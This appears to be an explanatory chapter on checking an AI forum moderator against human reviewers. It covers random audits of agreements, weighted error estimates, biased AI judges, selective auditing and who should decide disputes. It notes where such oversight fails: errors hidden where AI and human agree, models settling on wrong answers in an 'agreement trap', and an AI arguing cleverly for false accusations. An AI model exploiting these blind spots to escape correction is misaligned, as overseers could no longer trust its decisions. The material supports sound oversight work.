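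Who is right can depend on who flagged the case, as the section on probability showed. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one, and used a third test to check the 86 results where they differed. The third test agreed with the new one in 64 per cent of them. Among newly collected samples, it agreed with the new test in 26 of the 35 cases where only the established test was positive, but in 16 of the 33 where only the new test was. The researchers did not change any results on this basis, because the third test also makes errors.

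Accuracy can also vary sharply between types of case. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges that checked whether other AIs had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of the successes among the shortest records, but only 18 to 48 per cent among the longest.

A small first audit can show which records to check next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), researchers checked 350 LinkedIn records that an AI had labelled and estimated that the AI missed 22 cases for every false alarm, so they focused their second round on records it had not flagged. When they added a rule about location to the AI's labels, the ratio fell to 2.7, which under their method meant checking both flagged and unflagged records.

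The size of a disagreement matters too. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) studied an AI that rates the urgency of patients' readings on a four-level scale. The AI gave a higher rating than most clinicians in 105 cases, and physicians re-examined only the 17 where the gap was at least two levels. Clinicians agreed exactly with each other only 60 per cent of the time, so a gap of one level is weak evidence of a mistake. Re-examining a few of the other 88 cases would have tested that assumption.

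The tests in the section on ambiguity can identify messages that the rule leaves open. The AI and its overseer may also agree on such messages. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), three families of AI models all missed 57 of 110 defects in computer code. Two raters agreed that in 44 of the 57, the written specification never settled what the code should do. Another model, asked a different question about the same cases, counted 38. Investigators therefore need a third option, "the rule doesn't settle this", for agreements as well as disagreements.

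### Investigating a case in depth

Some of the AI's arguments will be too long for an investigator to check completely. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI defends it. Randomly choosing what to check can provide that known chance.

Suppose the AI accuses a member of pursuing someone across threads and cites 20 posts. If 5 of the citations are false, an investigator who reads 9 posts at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding a false one. If only one is false, the chance is 45 per cent. More checks catch more false accusations, but they also make it more likely that the investigator will reject a true one by mistake. If the investigator misreads 2 per cent of posts and rejects an accusation after one failed check, reading 9 posts will lead them to reject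 about one true accusation in six.

### An audit of 10,000 decisions

Suppose the AI and the reviewer judge the same 10,000 messages, each with a correct yes/no answer. The AI is right on 97 per cent and the reviewer on 90 per cent. Both are wrong on 2 per cent, as in the earlier example of shared errors.

| | Messages | AI wrong | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 900 | 100 | 800 |
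| They agree | 9,100 | 200 | 200 |

Investigators who are always right would find 100 of the AI's 300 errors by checking all 900 disagreements. The other 200 errors are among the 9,100 agreements, so if the investigators also check 500 agreements at random, they should find about 11 more (500 × 200/9,100).

About 1 in 45 checked agreements reveals an AI error, compared with 1 in 9 checked disagreements. The random audit is therefore a slow way to find errors and is mainly useful for estimating how many remain. The 11 errors may also reveal a kind of message that both the AI and its overseer misjudge, and the forum could then search for more messages of that kind.

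McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, found that a system using two simple classifiers to rate threats on a computer network made most of its errors when the classifiers agreed. Across 82,332 records, these cases accounted for 57 per cent of all errors and 91 per cent of the dangerous ones, in which the system underrated a threat. The 91 per cent is partly a result of the design, because the system takes the more serious rating whenever the classifiers differ. When the researchers enlarged one classifier, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but disagreement fell from 15.3 to 13.8 per cent and a slightly larger share of the errors occurred when the classifiers agreed.

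An audit that finds no errors does not prove that there are none. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second model agreed with all 40 decisions it reviewed, which is still compatible with a disagreement rate of about 7 per cent. By the same calculation, finding no errors in 500 agreements would be compatible with about 54 errors among the 9,100.

### Turning the sample into an estimate

If the forum checks 500 of its 9,100 agreements at random and finds 11 errors, it can estimate that the agreements contain about 200 errors in total, because each checked message represents 18.2 messages. The 95 per cent range is wide, from roughly 86 to 314. Adding the 100 errors from the disagreements puts the AI's accuracy between about 96 and 98 per cent.

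This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the forum might have drawn equals the true number. It stays unbiased even if some messages are more likely to be sampled than others, as long as every message has some chance of being sampled and the forum knows that chance.

Suppose the forum suspects 1,000 of the agreements because they come from heated threads, and these contain 120 of the 200 shared errors. It checks 300 of them and finds 36 errors, then checks 200 of the other 8,100 and finds 2. Applying the combined rate of 38 errors in 500 checks to all 9,100 agreements would give 692 errors, more than three times the true number. The forum should instead count each error found in the heated threads as 3.33 errors and each error found elsewhere as 40.5, which gives an estimate of 201.

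*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a design of this kind for passages from company filings. Its main audit covered 200 of the 447 passages that only a minority of the models' votes had flagged, and about 350 of the roughly 22,700 that no model had flagged. The researchers kept the sampling probabilities so they could weight the results. Without such weights, a targeted sample can mislead. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), an AI judge's predictions partly determined which cases humans checked. The researchers used unweighted counts and warn that the resulting error rates do not describe the whole population.

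Ameur and colleagues show how to make the estimate more precise by combining the audit with a prediction for every case:

estimated accuracy = average of [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

For message i, mᵢ is the predicted chance that the AI is right, φᵢ is the known chance of auditing the message, and Rᵢ is 1 if the audit includes the message and 0 if not. Yᵢ is 1 if the investigators find that the AI was right and 0 if they find that it was wrong. If the predictions are too optimistic, the audit results lower the estimate by the right amount on average. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the prediction for a message doesn't use that message's own audit result.

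In one study's simulations with four AI agents, correcting an AI judge's scores with one fixed pair of error rates left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, because the judge's error rates varied with the kind of work each agent produced. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) also used a single correction, multiplying an AI's counts from 19,405 papers by 0.415 after a human check of 1,000. That multiplier may be accurate for the whole collection but wrong for any one part of it.

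The best way to divide the checks depends on whether the forum wants to find AI errors or only measure the AI's accuracy. Checking 900 disagreements and 500 agreements finds about 111 errors. If the forum only wanted to measure accuracy, it should divide the same 1,400 checks according to the size of each group and how much the results vary within it, which means checking about 245 disagreements and 1,155 agreements. This would reduce the margin of error on the estimated number of AI errors from about 114 to 78, but the investigators would find only about 53 errors.

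The forum should also decide in advance when to stop reviewing cases. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every case. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5 per cent of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5 per cent, but they were wider.

### If the investigators make the same mistake

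Random sampling ensures that the audited messages represent the rest, but not that the investigators judge them correctly. If the investigators repeat half of the errors that the AI and the reviewer share, they will find 5 or 6 errors among the 500 agreements and estimate that there are 100 instead of 200. If they repeat all of the shared errors, they will find none. A larger audit would only make the wrong figure more precise, because it would still estimate how the investigators would judge every message.

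*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for AI judges that compare pairs of answers. If a judge usually prefers elaborate answers, we cannot tell from its verdicts whether it overrates them or they really are better, because raising the assumed quality of every elaborate answer and lowering the assumed bias by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate the two explanations.

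The researchers found two ways around this. One is to have the judge compare plain and elaborate versions of the same content, since any preference must then come from the presentation. The other is to use a few trusted labels, at least ten in their tests, to check whether a proposed correction makes the judge more accurate.

A forum could test its investigators by rewording a message more politely without changing anything that matters under the policy. If they change their answer, they are reacting to tone. This test needs no answer key, but it can only expose shared habits that someone thought to test for.

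### Choosing which cases people see

Disagreement is a tempting way to decide where human attention should go, but it can be a poor one. In the study of scientific papers mentioned earlier, Tan and colleagues used 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and tried to predict each paper's average review score. Their preferred rule for choosing what a person should assess gives each aspect of a paper a value:

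value of asking = (relevance)² × residual uncertainty

Relevance is how strongly the human's view of that aspect predicts the outcome once the AI's scores are known. Residual uncertainty is how much the human's view varies in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, so a constant bias in those scores doesn't increase it.

Picking the two aspects with the largest predicted disagreement raised the average error by 0.08 to 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, compared with the preferred rule. Picking two or three at random raised it by 0.08 to 0.17, so predicted disagreement was hardly better than chance. However, the preferred rule chose evidence, originality and significance for every paper, and a fixed list did just as well. A language model had also extracted the "human" assessments from the same reviews whose scores the researchers were predicting, which probably made the results look better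 than they would in practice.

The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4 per cent of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people fully review a random share of cases and always assess rare but important aspects such as ethics. On the forum, credible threats of violence would deserve the same treatment.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted review with random checks. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and each of the others with a small fixed probability. A second model can supply the score, so disagreement between models could count as low confidence.

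The threshold moves each time the expert finds an error. Suppose the forum is willing to let about 10 per cent of the AI's errors escape review, and spot-checks 5 per cent of the confident decisions. An error found in a spot check then raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it, because each spot-check error represents many others that nobody saw.

Over a long run, this keeps the share of missed errors close to the target, even if the AI's behaviour changes. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because the share can deviate from the target by up to (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the step size, γ is the spot-check probability and n is the expected number of errors. With η at 0.1, γ at 0.05 and the forum's 300 errors, the share could be 10 percentage points off target. The proof assumes that the expert is always right.

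A score that identified suspicious agreements would reduce the need for random checks. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) presents one for panels of AI judges. The score rises when the judges are divided, when one judge's confidence doesn't fit the others' answers, or when changes such as swapping the order of two answers alter the verdicts. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the panel's majority was wrong on 34 per cent of all items and on 20 per cent of the half with the lowest risk scores. The score can help overseers decide which verdicts to check first, but the low-risk half still contains too many errors to leave unchecked.

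### Letting AI models settle a disagreement

AI models can also discuss a disagreement before anyone else decides who is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models hard exam questions that exactly one of them had initially answered correctly. In up to five rounds, the models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave a final answer.

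This judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent when the two models had to defend their original answers in a debate and 57.0 per cent when it read separate arguments from each. But the better model in each pair had initially been right on 64.6 per cent of the questions, so anyone who knew which model that was could have been right slightly more often by accepting its initial answers.

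The models came to agree in at least 96 per cent of cases, and one judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. That judge therefore gave almost no protection when the models settled on a wrong answer, a problem Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only about 38 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random between the two original answers would have been right half the time.

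A forum that used such discussions should keep the models' original answers and include the settled disputes in its audits. Otherwise its log would show agreement in cases where the models' initial disagreement had been a warning.

### Who should have the last word?

Someone has to decide what happens to a message today, whatever the audit finds. Many organisations let the human's answer stand, and some of the best reasons for this have little to do with accuracy. A member whose message is removed can ask a person for an explanation and hold that person responsible. A human veto also limits the damage if the AI has a systematic fault, which it would otherwise repeat in every similar case. The AI's record comes from past messages, so it may do worse when the forum changes.

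The cost can be high. In the example of 10,000 messages, the final accuracy depends on who decides the 900 disagreements.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions among the 900 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 800 | 90% |
| The AI | 100 | 97% |
| A second person who is right in 80% of disputes | 180 | 96.2% |
| A second person who is right in 95% of disputes | 45 | 97.6% |

The forum makes 700 more mistakes if the reviewer always prevails than if the AI always does. A second person who settles the disputes improves on the AI only if they are right in more than 89 per cent of them. Someone with more time and the full thread might meet that demanding standard.

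Formal authority to override an AI may also achieve little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions for real oversight. Overseers must know that they are allowed to override the system, and their training should include cases where it is known to be wrong. They need to see its confidence and limits when they decide, and overriding it must not harm their careers. A reviewer who has to meet an hourly quota may approve whatever the AI suggests, which leaves the forum with someone to blame but no independent check on the AI.

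If the forum keeps two entries for each disputed message, it can let the human decide without assuming the human is right. The first entry records the decision that applies and who is responsible for it. The second records the best current estimate of the right answer and the evidence for it. Only the second should be used to measure the AI's accuracy or train it.

The forum can also choose its default according to which mistake is easier to undo. It might hide a suspected telephone number as soon as either side flags it, because revealing the number to members can't be undone. It might leave up a suspected insult about someone's soldering until a second person has read the thread.
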